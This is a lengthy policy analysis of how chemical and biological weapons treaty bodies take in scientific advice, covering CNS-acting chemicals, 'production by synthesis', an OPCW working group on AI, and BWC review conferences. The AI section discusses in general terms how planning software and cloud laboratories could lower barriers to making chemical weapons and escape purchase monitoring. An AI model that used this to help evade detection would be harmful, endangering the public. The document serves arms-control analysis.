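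The main scientific issue is the safety margin, the gap between the dose that makes a person unconscious and the dose that kills. An anaesthetist measures the dose for one patient and can help that patient breathe. An aerosol spreads unevenly, so one person may inhale far more than another in the same room. People also differ in how strongly they react, and police need a quick effect, which requires a higher dose. The Board concluded that chemicals that are safe in a hospital can have a very low safety margin as aerosols. It said that they do not meet the definition of a riot control agent and that their use in law enforcement had already caused deaths and permanent harm.

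#### What the Conference decided

The Executive Council recommended a decision in March 2021, and the Conference adopted it on 1 December. The narrow operative sentence in the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) records members' understanding that the aerosolised use of these chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes", which the treaty permits. Members also noted that munitions and devices designed to cause harm by releasing such aerosols would be chemical weapons.

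The decision did not change the treaty's wording or add anything to its schedules. It does not affect medicine, research or any other permitted purpose. It also does not cover delivery by injection or dart, or chemicals that work in other ways. The ICRC welcomed the text but warned that nobody should take these gaps as permission to use other toxic chemicals as police weapons.

Members also stated that their understanding rested on the current state of knowledge, and asked that the Board keep the subject under review and report on it at least at every review conference. This makes the decision unusually easy to revisit. If a chemist found a compound with a wide safety margin even as an aerosol, a government could cite the members' statement as grounds for reopening the question.

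#### The vote

Switzerland had hoped for consensus, but its delegation said in a statement published by the OPCW that many years of discussion now justified a vote, and asked for a roll call. The text had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021).

The result was 85 in favour and 10 against, with 33 abstentions. Abstentions do not count as votes, so the sponsors had 89 per cent, well above the two-thirds they needed. If abstentions had counted, the decision would have needed 86 votes and failed by one.

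Some countries that abstained said they disliked the process more than the content, and several objected to the increasing use of votes at the OPCW. Iran and Russia formally dissociated themselves from the decision. According to TASS, Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the text did not specify which chemicals it covered and said there were about 10,000 such substances, many of them used in farming and medicine.

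The decision restricts only one way of using these chemicals for one purpose, so the complaint about numbers misses its main point. Nothing changes for a hospital or farm supplier with any of the 10,000. Shulgin's point matters more for a police force that wants to know whether a particular compound counts as acting on the central nervous system, because it won't find the answer in the decision or on any list.

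Opponents also argued that the decision was in effect an amendment, and that its sponsors had bypassed the amendment procedure in Article XV. The sponsors did benefit from avoiding that procedure, since the decision drew ten votes against and a single one would have defeated a formal amendment. They reply that they were applying a condition already in Article II, which requires the types and quantities of a toxic chemical to fit its permitted purpose, and that a chemical fails this condition if police cannot control the dose.

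This reading seems sound for the opioids in the Board's examples. Applying it to every chemical that acts on the central nervous system, including any that might prove safer, is a larger step, and here the opponents have a better case that the majority made a new rule. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* points out that the ten may not feel bound by the decision. ANI reported that the US State Department nevertheless saw a benefit, because states could no longer pass off work on offensive aerosols as preparation for law enforcement. Other governments can now cite an agreed text when they challenge such a programme, even if the state running it voted against the text.

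### "Produced by synthesis"

Plants that produce more than a certain amount of unlisted organic chemicals "by synthesis" must be declared. Negotiators discussing chemical production in the late 1980s were thinking mainly of the processes armies had used to make nerve and blister agents. Companies were already making many other chemicals with microbes and enzymes, according to the OPCW working group on the convergence of chemistry and biology.

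People can disagree about whether fermentation counts as synthesis. In a brewery's fermentation tank, yeast turns sugar into ethanol, an organic chemical, by breaking and forming chemical bonds. A chemist may call this synthesis because it produces a new molecule, while a trade official may say that the brewery grew the product rather than synthesising it. The question became more important as biotechnology companies learned to redesign cells.

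Within eight months of the treaty's entry into force, the Conference decided that, for scheduled chemicals, "production" includes biological production (OPCW, *Meaning of “Production” as Defined in Article II, Subparagraph 12(a)*, 1997). A Schedule 1 toxin is equally dangerous whether it is made by chemical synthesis or by living cells, and the decision affected few production plants.

The question was harder for unlisted chemicals, because the rule could affect thousands of ordinary businesses. In November 1998 the Conference referred the question to the Board. According to the OPCW's *Meaning of “Production by Synthesis” in Part IX of the Verification Annex* (1998), the Board was to study only the scientific and technical side and report its findings "without making any recommendations".

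#### The Board's answers

The Board replied in April 1999. Carpenter, who introduced the report as the Board's Vice-Chairman, wrote in *The First Year of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board* that scientists could no longer draw a clear line between chemical and biological processes. The Board thought the rules should emphasise the product over the process. It expected almost no extra declarations at first, but advised members to keep watching because industry might later make more chemicals with biological systems.

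The Director-General passed this on and invited the Council to consider it. The Conference decided that everyone should continue studying the question until its next session, in May 2000.

In 2012 the Board endorsed the convergence working group's firmer answer that any process designed to form a chemical substance should count as synthesis. In its final report two years later, the group cited an estimate that biological processes would account for about 10 per cent of chemical production by 2020. It accepted that many plants using these processes would pose little risk to the treaty and suggested that members could exempt some, such as makers of alcoholic drinks and biofuels. A second working group, on verification, also recommended exemptions in 2015, so that inspectors could concentrate on plants that mattered more.

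The Secretariat held two technical meetings on the recommendations in 2016 with government experts and the chemical industry. The participants disagreed even on the basic terms. Some governments' definitions included fermentation but excluded fermentation with an enzyme catalyst, although both depend on enzymes. Other governments counted substances extracted from plants as biologically produced. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Twenty-Fourth Session* (2016), the Secretariat decided it needed more information before it could propose anything.

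#### Breweries and the 2017 survey

The Secretariat therefore asked members how many plants they would have to declare if they followed the Board's advice. Only 32 replied, about a sixth of the membership. Twelve said they already declared plants regardless of the process, although four of these made exceptions, such as for alcoholic drinks. Seventeen said they did not, and three gave no answer. Identical plants can therefore be subject to declaration in one country but not in another.

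The OPCW's *Results of the Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2017) explains much of the reluctance. Without exemptions, the members that replied would have had to declare 2,904 more sites that make food and drink and 182 more that make biofuels. Excluding those categories, the increase was about 60 sites, 23 of them in pharmaceuticals. Breweries were at least as common in 1999, so the Board had presumably excluded them when it predicted a negligible effect.

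Sixty sites would be a modest burden and would probably include the ones of most interest to inspectors. The Secretariat noted that multipurpose batch plants are more relevant to the treaty than single-product plants because their owners can convert them more easily. But the estimate is rough, because several governments could not give exact figures, some left out whole industries, and most members did not reply.

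The Secretariat concluded that the results should inform further consultations. The Conference does not appear to have made a decision since. In its 2023 report the Board recommended more study of how synthetic biology could affect verification, but did not again ask members to settle the phrase. Arias responded that changes in production technology deserved in-depth examination and were one of the Secretariat's main priorities.

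The unresolved phrase affects routine inspections but not the ban itself. Inspectors choose which plants to visit from those that governments declare, and at least 17 countries leave some or all of their plants that use biological processes out of their declarations.

### Did shocks or advice move governments?

| | Novichoks | Central nervous system chemicals | "Produced by synthesis" |
|---|---|---|---|
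| First event in the dispute | Press reports, September 1992 | Moscow siege, October 2002 | Conference's request to the Board, November 1998 |
| The Board's advice | Too little information in 2012; advice on request in July 2018 | Low safety margin, and not riot control agents (April 2018) | No clear line between processes (1999); count any process (2012) |
| Shocking event | Salisbury, March 2018 | The Moscow siege itself | None |
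| Procedure used | Simplified change to the schedules | Conference decision by vote | Studies and consultations |
| Time from first event to rule | 27 years 9 months | 19 years 1 month | Unresolved after 28 years |
| Time from the Board's advice to rule | 23 months | 43 months | Unresolved after more than 27 years |

A sceptic could conclude from this record that governments respond to shocks and ignore scientists. The Novichok case fits that view well. Members left the schedules unchanged for 25 years after the first public reports, then agreed on a change within 21 months of the poisoning. The argument over synthesis fits too. The Board gave much the same answer twice, but no disaster followed and members went on consulting.

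The Moscow siege does not fit this explanation easily. It killed about 130 people, far more than the Novichok poisonings in England, yet the rule took 19 years. Governments seem to act after a shock mainly when enough of them see it as a violation. One likely reason for the delay is that Russia had acted on its own territory to end a mass hostage-taking. Governments that sympathised with its aim, or wanted to keep similar options for their own police, had little reason to press for a ban. The Salisbury attackers used a military nerve agent in another country, whose allies were willing to draft a proposal.

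Defenders of the Board could reply that its earlier work lets governments act quickly once they want to. The 2021 decision is the best evidence for this. Its preamble relies on the Board's explanation of the safety margin, and Jakob records that several countries cited the Board's assessment as a reason for voting in favour. Without that assessment, the sponsors would have had to win an argument about pharmacology as well as law. Even with it, they needed more than three years after the 2018 report and did not persuade the opponents.

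The Novichok change supports this reply much less. The Board had no useful advice ready in March 2018, because in 2012 it had said that it knew too little to comment. But members had a group of experts who could answer a question in about two months, and a procedure with fixed deadlines. These probably saved time, although the sponsors may also have relied on their own defence laboratories.

The effect of the shock is also hard to separate from that of the science. The Salisbury attack gave governments a motive to act, but it also produced samples of an agent that the Board had known only from the writings of a former Soviet scientist. The Director-General then had firm grounds for asking members to share what they knew. The attack moved governments partly because it supplied evidence that secrecy had kept from the Board.

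A rule's cost to businesses and governments may matter as much as either shock or advice. Novichoks have almost no peaceful use, so scheduling them burdened hardly any businesses. Supporters of the law enforcement decision stressed that it created no financial obligations. But a broad definition of synthesis would bring breweries and biofuel plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and their owners would complain to their governments. Both successful changes also had sponsors who drafted a text and pressed for it over months or years. No government seems to have done the same for a definition of "produced by synthesis".

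Three cases are too few to tell these causes apart. The dispute over synthesis may yet provide a fairer test of the value of early advice. If inspectors ever caught a state using engineered cells to make a chemical weapon, members would already have the Board's definition, a set of suggested exemptions and a rough count of the plants affected, whereas they had nothing comparable for Novichoks in March 2018.

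## The Board's review of artificial intelligence

The Scientific Advisory Board recommended a working group on AI in May 2024, and the group published its findings in March 2026. It concluded that AI is already changing areas of chemistry that matter to the CWC, and that software and automated laboratories could make a weapons programme harder to notice. None of its 16 recommendations would change the treaty's text or add a chemical to its schedules. As of early December 2026, the OPCW did not appear to have published a formal response.

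### How AI reached the Board's agenda

According to the OPCW working group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Board had followed AI for more than a decade. In 2012 it noted the growth of shared chemical databases. It discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017, and a year later it advised the OPCW to keep assessing the field.

One of the best-known warnings came from outside the OPCW. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, holds a conference every two years on how chemistry and biology are converging and what that means for the two treaties. For the 2021 conference, the organisers asked a small American drug-discovery company to discuss how someone might misuse software like theirs. The company's scientists tried this on a computer, and the program proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly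 toxic, some of them related to known chemical warfare agents. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described the result in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* and admitted that the company had never thought about misuse before the invitation.

The number is often quoted without the main caveat that these were predictions. The company made none of the molecules, and a high toxicity score does not show that a chemical is stable or can be made.

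The Board held its own workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, three months after the paper came out. In its 2023 report to the review conference, it advised the OPCW to monitor the risks and opportunities closely. Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, invited ten outside experts to a two-day meeting in April 2024. IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture took part, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. The Board made its recommendation the following month.

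| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22–23 April 2024 | Expert meeting at the OPCW |
| 27–31 May 2024 | The Board recommends a working group at its thirty-eighth session |
| July 2024 | Arias tells the Executive Council that he will set one up |
| 22–24 October 2024 | Global conference on AI and the CWC in Rabat, Morocco |
| 1 January 2025 | The group's one-year mandate begins |
| 9–11 April 2025 | First formal meeting, in The Hague |
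| 24–26 June 2025 | Second formal meeting, in Shanghai |
| 16–18 September 2025 | Third formal meeting, at the OPCW's Centre for Chemistry and Technology |
| 31 December 2025 | The mandate ends |
| 3 March 2026 | The OPCW issues the report |

Morocco and the OPCW co-hosted the Rabat conference, which drew 190 participants from 46 member states, a little under a quarter of the membership. Besides the risks of AI, participants discussed how poorer countries could share in its benefits, a theme that the OPCW (2025) stressed in its own account of the event.

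The group worked quickly by the Board's standards, but its report appeared 21 months after the Board had asked for the group. The group could not start work for the first seven of those months.

### The group and its questions

The group had 15 members from 14 countries. Some sat on the Board, and the others came from universities and from technology and chemical companies. Board member Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired the group, and Hajar Mousannif was her deputy. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, both supported the review. The United States and the European Union paid for the work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting.

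Arias asked the group to assess the state of the art and likely near-term progress in six technical areas. For each area, the members had to say what had newly become possible, which obstacles were likely to last, and which non-technical factors might speed up or slow down adoption. He also asked them what signs might reveal misuse, which AI tools were mature enough for the OPCW to use, and how AI would change the chemical industry and verification. Finally, he asked what safeguards against misuse already existed and how the OPCW could encourage responsible use.

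The members divided the six areas among four subgroups:

| Subgroup | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Synthesis and automation | Software that plans how to make chemicals; automated and remote laboratories |
| Data curation, protection and reliability | The OPCW's records, and how to use AI on them safely |
| Data prediction and fusion | Predicting a chemical's properties and its readings on instruments; combining data from several sensors |
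| Simulation and training | Virtual exercises for inspectors and emergency workers |

The subgroups' leaders came from Australia, Austria, South Africa and South Korea, according to Hotchkiss and Mousannif's slide presentation of the results, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The whole group had to reach consensus on every finding.

The working group heard 26 presentations, ten of them from its own members. Keunhong Jeong, the South Korean subgroup leader, is an author of at least five studies cited in the OPCW report, including work on predicting the properties of nerve agents. Few chemists publish on this subject, so some overlap was probably unavoidable. The overlap is still a reason for the Board to examine the claims about prediction with some care before adopting the report.

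### What AI changes in chemistry

Chemists usually plan how to make a molecule by working backwards from it to simpler ingredients. Programs trained on records of past reactions can now suggest such plans, and other programs estimate a molecule's properties before anyone has made it. Drug companies use both to save time. The group warned that the same software could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a toxic chemical, and that some suppliers do little or nothing to check who their users are.

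Some of these predictions are already good. The OPCW report cites a 2018 study of 190,000 chemicals in which software averaged 87 per cent balanced accuracy across nine toxicity tests, a measure that gives equal weight to accuracy on toxic and harmless chemicals. Repeated animal tests gave the same result only 81 per cent of the time. However, the software had learned from large amounts of existing test data, and an average over so many chemicals is weak evidence of its accuracy for an unusual one that few laboratories have studied.

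The group also examined two kinds of automated laboratory. Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions over the internet, and the company's robots carry out the experiment at its site. RAND, an American research institute, counted 15 organisations offering such services in 2025. In a self-driving laboratory, software also analyses each result and chooses the next experiment. Most automated laboratories are still in advanced research centres, but suppliers now sell standard modules for them, and the group expected these laboratories to spread.

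#### Less need for hands-on skill

Making a chemical weapon has always required tacit knowledge, the practical skill that chemists gain by fixing failed experiments and that is hard to learn from a book. Producers have also had to obtain ingredients and specialised equipment. The group concluded that planning software and automation could reduce the need for tacit knowledge by taking over tasks such as choosing reaction conditions.

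The evidence for this conclusion is mostly indirect. The group relied on published reviews of how laboratories are changing, which describe trained researchers working faster and sharing equipment more easily. The reviews do not show that a beginner could produce a nerve agent. Someone with a computer-generated plan would also still need a supplier or a cloud laboratory to provide the ingredients. The group often says only that these tools "could" or "may" lower barriers, but its chapter on prediction states that public access to such software does lower them and makes misuse more feasible for people with little formal training in chemistry.

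#### The usual signs of a weapons programme

Governments often look for secret programmes by tracking purchases of chemicals and equipment. This works less well if a customer designs a molecule at home and a company abroad does all the physical work. The customer buys neither the ingredients nor the equipment, so monitoring purchases may give "only a partial picture", according to the OPCW report.

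The group therefore suggested that authorities also look for digital signs, such as unusual patterns of questions to planning software or attempts to hide who is asking. But these signs are in private companies' records, which neither the OPCW nor most governments can see. A user who runs free software on his own computer may leave no record with any company.

Cloud laboratories may be easier to supervise. They are businesses with physical addresses in countries that must control toxic chemicals under the CWC. They can also log every order in full, which ordinary laboratories seldom do. A cloud laboratory that screened its customers and kept its logs could give investigators better evidence than they get today, though the group noted that this depends on how its owners design and run it.

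### Chemicals outside the schedules

The schedules leave out thousands of chemicals that resemble known warfare agents and may be about as lethal, according to the OPCW report. Someone might also find ways to make a known agent from unlisted ingredients, which the group called "blind spots" in verification.

The group proposed that the OPCW use AI to look for these gaps before anyone exploits them, so that inspectors could prepare detectors and protective equipment in advance. It added that the same work might identify chemicals for future changes to the schedules, but it did not recommend a change now or name any candidates.

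This restraint makes legal sense because a weapon designed with AI would be illegal from the start under the general purpose criterion, as the imaginary Compound Q would be. Arias described a real case on 10 March in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Five European governments had written to him that, according to their investigations, a lethal toxin had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The schedules do not list this toxin. Arias replied that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people makes it a chemical weapon, regardless of where it comes from.

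But the ban does not settle which chemicals and sites members must declare, and the group asked nothing of them on this point. None of its recommendations addresses who should make a declaration when a customer in one country directs a laboratory in another. Hotchkiss and Mousannif explain the general approach by calling the analysis "policy-neutral" and leaving political considerations to the Director-General and the member states. Members can leave such a question open for decades even when scientists have answered it, as the long dispute over "production by synthesis" shows.

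The proposed search for gaps is also risky, because a good map of lethal, unlisted chemicals would help an attacker as well as an inspector. Some governments kept quiet about the Novichoks for a similar reason. The group wanted the OPCW to keep confidential declarations on computers with no outside connection, but when it recommended mapping chemicals, it did not say who should be allowed to see the results.

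AI may help more immediately with the four entries that members added to Schedule 1 in 2019, about which governments have published very little. The group thought that software could estimate the missing properties and give a first indication of whether inspectors' current procedures are adequate. But programs have the least data to learn from on these chemicals, so their estimates may be poor. Measurements from the governments that have studied the agents would be more useful, and predictions might give those governments an excuse to keep withholding their data.

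### The recommendations

The 16 recommendations fall into five groups: continued monitoring, outreach, verification, the OPCW's own readiness and training, and help for member states. Half concern how the OPCW could use AI itself or prepare its staff for it. Only one, on partnerships between countries, expressly calls for member states to act.

#### Outreach

Four recommendations concern people outside the OPCW. The Secretariat should keep a list of companies and projects that offer AI tools for planning synthesis, paying special attention to those that anyone can use without an identity check, and should tell them about the risks. It should build closer ties with international bodies that work on AI safety, and with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals. It should also work with experts from member states to list signs of misuse.

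The OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, so it can only try to persuade these companies. The Spiez episode suggests this is worth doing, because a drug discovery company had not considered the danger until someone asked about it.

#### Verification

The most practical proposal concerns the declarations that about 90 member states submit, in six languages. Nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting, and they range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. According to the OPCW report, staff have to type the contents of the non-standard declarations into a database by hand, and many older records exist only on paper.

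The group recommended an AI system that would convert all these documents into searchable text, translate them and extract the important figures, with an expert approving each record. Among other things, this would help staff find cases where one country's declared exports of a chemical do not match another's declared imports. The proposal follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has begun to develop similar tools for its nuclear inspections. The agency keeps each document as the government submitted it, including any mistakes, and people still make every decision that matters for verification.

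The group advised the OPCW to start with a small pilot under close human supervision, and to expand it as confidence in the system grew. Comparable systems elsewhere had needed a large initial investment. The group also recommended reviewing other verification tasks that AI could improve, such as studying satellite images before an inspection.

Detection is another such area. Instruments identify a chemical by comparing its reading with a library of known readings, but these libraries cover only a fraction of existing molecules. Software can predict the readings of chemicals that no laboratory has measured, and can combine data from different sensors to reduce false alarms. The group wanted designated laboratories to help test such programs first. It also hoped to learn from the OPCW's AI Research Challenge, which supports research on these methods.

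#### Readiness, training and help for members

The group said the OPCW should hire data scientists and software engineers. The Board had made much the same request in 2024 and 2025, and Arias had welcomed it without promising any posts. The need is now more pressing, because without such staff the OPCW could not build most of the recommended systems or judge those that companies offered to sell it.

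Other recommendations in this set cover a secure chatbot for staff, the mapping of unlisted chemicals, and virtual exercises in which inspectors could practise for situations too dangerous to stage. For member states, the group proposed a training programme on AI and its misuse, and a "twinning" arrangement to pair countries experienced in AI with others that are just starting.

#### Continued monitoring

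The group's first recommendation is that the OPCW continue monitoring AI now that the mandate has ended. It could do this through regular assessments by Secretariat staff, meetings of experts, small groups within the Board, or some combination. The group also recommends formal monitoring of automated laboratories, including contact with their developers and practical exercises.

This advice matters because the group also concluded that no single time-limited assessment could be enough. Yet the recommendation leaves open which of the methods to use, how often to use it and who would pay. The group's 15 members have no further mandate, and the Board meets for only a few days a year and has many other subjects to cover. If nobody chooses a method, the next thorough examination of AI may be the Board's report for the coming review conference, probably in 2027.

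The group could have given member states a more definite recommendation to accept or refuse. For example, it could have asked for a short public update every six months, or named developments that should trigger a new review, such as a commercial laboratory that can run a whole project without a chemist.

### Leaving out the long term

The group chose to consider only AI developments directly relevant to the OPCW, leaving out what the OPCW report calls "speculative or long-term technological possibilities". This made sense because members from 14 countries had a year to reach consensus, and they were more likely to agree about existing tools than about forecasts. Governments that disliked a recommendation could also have easily dismissed a report full of predictions. Much of the advice, such as the system for declarations, would be useful however AI develops.

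The disadvantage is that AI changes within months, so developments expected in the long term can happen before the advice is delivered. The group held its last formal meeting in September 2025, and the Board was not due to consider the report until May 2026. The report has one paragraph on AI agents that pursue a broad goal for long periods with little human guidance. Such agents could connect the planning software to the automated laboratories, so they arguably deserved much more space.

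CWC members also take a long time to respond, as the disputes over Novichoks and central nervous system chemicals showed. If advisers wait until a capability exists, governments may have too little time to agree on a response. The near-term focus is easier to defend if somebody repeats the review regularly, so the report's vagueness about monitoring is probably its most serious weakness.

### After publication

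Arias told the Council in March that the report was already on the OPCW's website, although the Board still had to adopt it formally and he then had to endorse it. According to the OPCW text of his speech, he wanted governments to have the information as a basis for discussion. CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* lists an OPCW press release from the next day that called the report a landmark.

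The Board's session in May was the first opportunity to adopt the report. No adoption, endorsement or formal reply to the recommendations appears to be on public record, nor does any decision on them by the Executive Council or the Conference. Some of these steps may still have been taken, because the OPCW often publishes documents late. Its *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), for example, came out in December, more than two months after the group met.

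The Secretariat could carry out some of the advice without a decision by member states, such as starting the list of software suppliers or holding a workshop on signs of misuse. New staff and a large computer system would require money from donors or from the budget that the Conference approves. Unless Arias endorsed the report before he left office, endorsing it now falls to Sabrina Dallafior.

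## How BWC review conferences have examined science since 1980

BWC members have no body like the OPCW's Board, so they examine science themselves at their review conferences, which usually last three weeks. They have held nine since 1980. The conferences' main output on science has been a few sentences confirming that the ban in Article I covers the latest discoveries. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, that members never really carried out a systematic, in-depth review of science at the first eight.

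### From background paper to agreed sentence

Some months before a review conference, members meet briefly as a preparatory committee and request background papers on subjects such as compliance, finances and science. In 1980 the treaty's three depositary governments (the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote the science paper, with additions from Hungary and Sweden. UN officials later took over the task, which now belongs to the Implementation Support Unit. The officials mostly compile what members send them. For the 2006 and 2011 conferences they also used information from international organisations, according to final documents posted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

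Only five to ten members contributed to each science paper from 1980 to 2006, and Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States were the only ones to do so every time. The contributions also varied greatly in length and approach. *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, 2001) describes the seven sent for the 1996 conference. The United Kingdom sent 11 pages, the United States eight, Sweden six, Cuba three, Switzerland two and Germany one. Finland sent one line saying it had made no relevant developments. Some governments judged how much an advance mattered to the treaty, while others only described it, and the conference had no panel of scientists to reconcile their accounts.

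Diplomats read the background papers, as do the technical advisers whom some governments send with them. One person interviewed by Revill and colleagues found the papers useful as overviews, but according to the guide, it is unclear how much members rely on them, and discussion of them has typically been limited. Lentzos records in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that the preparatory committee for the 2022 conference ordered eight papers on other subjects in December 2021 and added one on science only the following April.

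A review conference opens with a general debate. A committee open to all members, the Committee of the Whole, then goes through the treaty article by article. The 2022 agenda, annexed to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), had 16 items, none on science. Science can come up under any article, but delegates have mostly discussed it under Article I. A delegation that wants the conference to recognise an advance proposes wording for that article. The committee's chair compiles all the proposals, delegates negotiate them, and the final plenary meeting adopts the result as part of a final declaration.

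In practice, BWC review conferences adopt text by consensus. The rules allow a vote after a 48-hour delay, but members had never held one as of the 2021 guide. A single government can therefore block a sentence, whereas CWC members outvoted ten opponents in 2021 on chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

Delegates spend little of this time on science itself. According to *CoW second reading starts and elements non-paper considered* (2022), a daily report from the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a civil society network, the committee discussed proposals on Articles I, II and III in one morning. The discussion of Article I also covered the use of weapons and a possible protocol. Delegates were working from the previous conference's declaration with new proposals inserted, which makes it easier to argue about wording than to examine an unfamiliar technique. One expert interviewed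 by Revill and colleagues warned that starting to negotiate text straight after the opening speeches can revive old arguments.

The clearest example of a scientific finding that reached the declaration comes from 1986. The depositaries' 1980 paper had considered only the chemical synthesis of toxins and expressed doubt that new techniques offered weapons makers a compelling advantage. The British paper of 1986, quoted in a University of Bradford lecture (2024), found "greater potential than was perhaps evident at the time" and pointed to genetic engineering as a more promising way to make toxins. That year's declaration named genetic engineering for the first time. The paper may not have been the only reason, since the technique was well known by then, but the declaration addressed the gap the British had identified.

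### What members have agreed about Article I

These sentences are additional understandings, which interpret the treaty or guide members in carrying it out but do not amend it. Under the general rules for interpreting treaties, a later agreement among the parties about what a text means helps determine its meaning.

| Conference | What members agreed about the scope of Article I |
|---|---|
| 1980 | It "has proved sufficiently comprehensive" to cover recent developments |
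| 1986 | It applies to developments in microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology, and covers "artificially created" agents and synthetic versions of toxins |
| 1991 | It covers agents and toxins "naturally or artificially created or altered" |
| 1996 | It also covers "their components", and applies to molecular biology and to applications of genome studies |
| 2001–2002 | No agreed text |
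| 2006 | It applies to all relevant developments "in the life sciences and in other fields of science" |
| 2011 and 2016 | Members kept the general wording |
| 2022 | No agreed text |

The 1986 declaration did the most to settle the status of engineered organisms. The shorter 1991 text left out the sentence on synthetic versions of toxins, as well as the words "or other biological agents", which returned in 1996. These omissions probably did no harm, because Article I contains the missing phrase and no later conference withdrew the 1986 statement. But they suggest that the wording was bargained over, and that not every change had a scientific reason.

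Before the 2001 conference, Pearson, a British arms control scholar, and the Czech microbiologist Bohumir Kriz led a NATO workshop in Prague to review the science more thoroughly. It brought together 49 experts from 19 countries. Speakers covered subjects such as genomics, immunology and drug delivery. Each had to describe the past five years in their field, forecast the next five, identify what someone might misuse, and say whether the 1996 wording was still broad enough. About half of the participants came from outside government, and the rest came from departments that would send or advise delegations.

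Six months later the conference had a draft declaration, which the Acronym Institute published. The draft's paragraph on worrying developments named the same five fields as in 1996. The workshop did not change the list, though it may have helped delegates understand the science.

In 2006 members stopped relying on lists and stated that Article I applies to all relevant scientific and technological developments, as recorded in a United Nations compilation for the following conference. Since then, naming a technique could draw attention to it but could hardly widen the ban. In the 2022 debate, according to BWPP, many delegations considered the 2016 text broad enough to cover every scientific development, while others wanted to highlight particular ones.

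### Why members prefer statements to definitions

An additional understanding needs no ratification and takes effect as soon as the conference adopts it. Amending the BWC would be slower and could leave members with different obligations, because under Article XI an amendment binds only the members that accept it.

The statements can also be vague on purpose. Pearson points out that the 1996 declaration introduces its list of fields with "inter alia", meaning "among other things", and describes them in broad terms, so a government cannot argue that members meant to exclude a technique they did not name. A definition has to draw a boundary, which a state could search for loopholes.

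During the 1990s talks on a verification protocol, members argued about whether to define the terms in Article I. The United Nations' *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) records both positions in a footnote. Some held that any definition would in effect amend the treaty without following the amendment procedure, which the negotiators had no mandate to do. Others replied that a verification system could not work without definitions, and that adopting them would not amend the treaty.

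The draft supports the first group's worry. Negotiators put square brackets around text they had not agreed on, including the heading of the chapter on definitions. One proposal defined a biological weapon as a weapon "specifically designed" to cause disease or other harm. That might have excluded bulk stocks of germs not yet loaded into weapons, although Article I clearly bans them. Another proposal limited "hostile purposes" to the use of such weapons by states. Under that definition, a government could have claimed that a sprayer it had built for a terrorist group served no hostile purpose.

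But the second group was right that inspections need precise terms. If a protocol required members to declare certain laboratories and vaccine plants, they would have to know whether two buildings on one campus counted as one facility, or whether a company that only bottled vaccine was producing it. The draft contained competing definitions of a facility, but none of its alternative wordings on vaccine counted separate bottling as production. Defining "facility" and "vaccine" would not have changed the ban, because neither word appears in Article I.

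The CWC's schedules determine what members declare without limiting what is illegal, which shows that a treaty can combine precise lists with a broad ban. Parts of the draft BWC protocol took the same approach, listing agents only "for the purpose of implementing this Protocol". The objection to definitions therefore seems strong for terms such as "biological agent" but weak for most others. The talks collapsed in 2001 before members had settled the matter, and any new plan for verification would raise it again.

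### An invented organism and a genome in a file

If a laboratory designed a bacterium from scratch, with a genome unlike that of any natural species, Article I would cover it because the article applies to agents whatever their origin. The 1986 statement confirms this by including "artificially created" agents. As with Compound Q, the bacterium's legality would depend on purpose and quantity.

The broad statement covers the new bacterium more clearly than the definition negotiators were considering in 1999, which described biological agents as organisms "either natural or genetically modified". A lawyer could argue that the bacterium is neither, since it does not occur in nature and nobody made it by modifying an existing species.

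The laboratory might instead have only the organism's genome, as a computer file, and never build the organism. The wording of Article I covers substances and hardware but not information. The 1996 statement added "components", but the word most naturally means physical parts, such as pieces of DNA. Members also agreed in 1996 that Article I applies to any application of genome studies, and in 2006 that it applies to all relevant developments, but neither statement makes information a biological agent.

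A state that designed the genome to build a weapon would still violate Article I, which also forbids members to "develop" such agents, because design is an early part of development. Giving the file to another state's weapons programme could break the separate promise not to assist anyone. Both breaches depend on the state's intent, so a vaccine institute could lawfully hold an identical file.

The method therefore leads to a clear answer about the organism but only a partial one about the file. It does not cover the practical questions a health or science ministry would ask, such as whether the institute may publish the file, who may download it, and whether a company should build the organism for a customer who sends in the file. Members could agree on guidance on these questions at a review conference, since additional understandings may include instructions, but they would first need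 to understand the technology well enough to agree on what the guidance should require.

### Reviewing science every year

A conference every five years leaves little time to review science, so members have tried using the years in between. In November 2002 they decided to hold a week-long meeting in each of the next three years to discuss agreed topics and promote "common understanding and effective action", according to the United Nations (2002). Similar programmes followed, and the 2011 conference made science a standing item at the yearly meetings from 2012 to 2015.

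More time did not lead to firmer conclusions. According to a report that BWPP quoted in 2016, the meetings' written results were "substantively weak" and agreeing on them took up a considerable share of the working time. Few delegates could name a constructive use for the results, and many participants thought that the format could achieve little more.

The 2016 review conference could not agree on a new programme. A year later the members agreed on one for 2018 to 2020, with eight days of expert meetings a year on five subjects. Two of those days were for science. The special topic of the 2018 science meeting was genome editing.

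#### The expert meeting of 2019

The next of these meetings took place in Geneva on 31 July and 2 August 2019, with Yury Nikolaichik of Belarus in the chair. The United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on review of developments* (2019) records that 96 delegations attended, along with 31 non-governmental organisations and research institutes. Governments submitted seven working papers, including an Australian one on synthetic biology and American and British ones on assessing risk. Three independent experts, all from institutions in the United States, spoke as guests, and one delegation asked for speakers from a wider range of regions.

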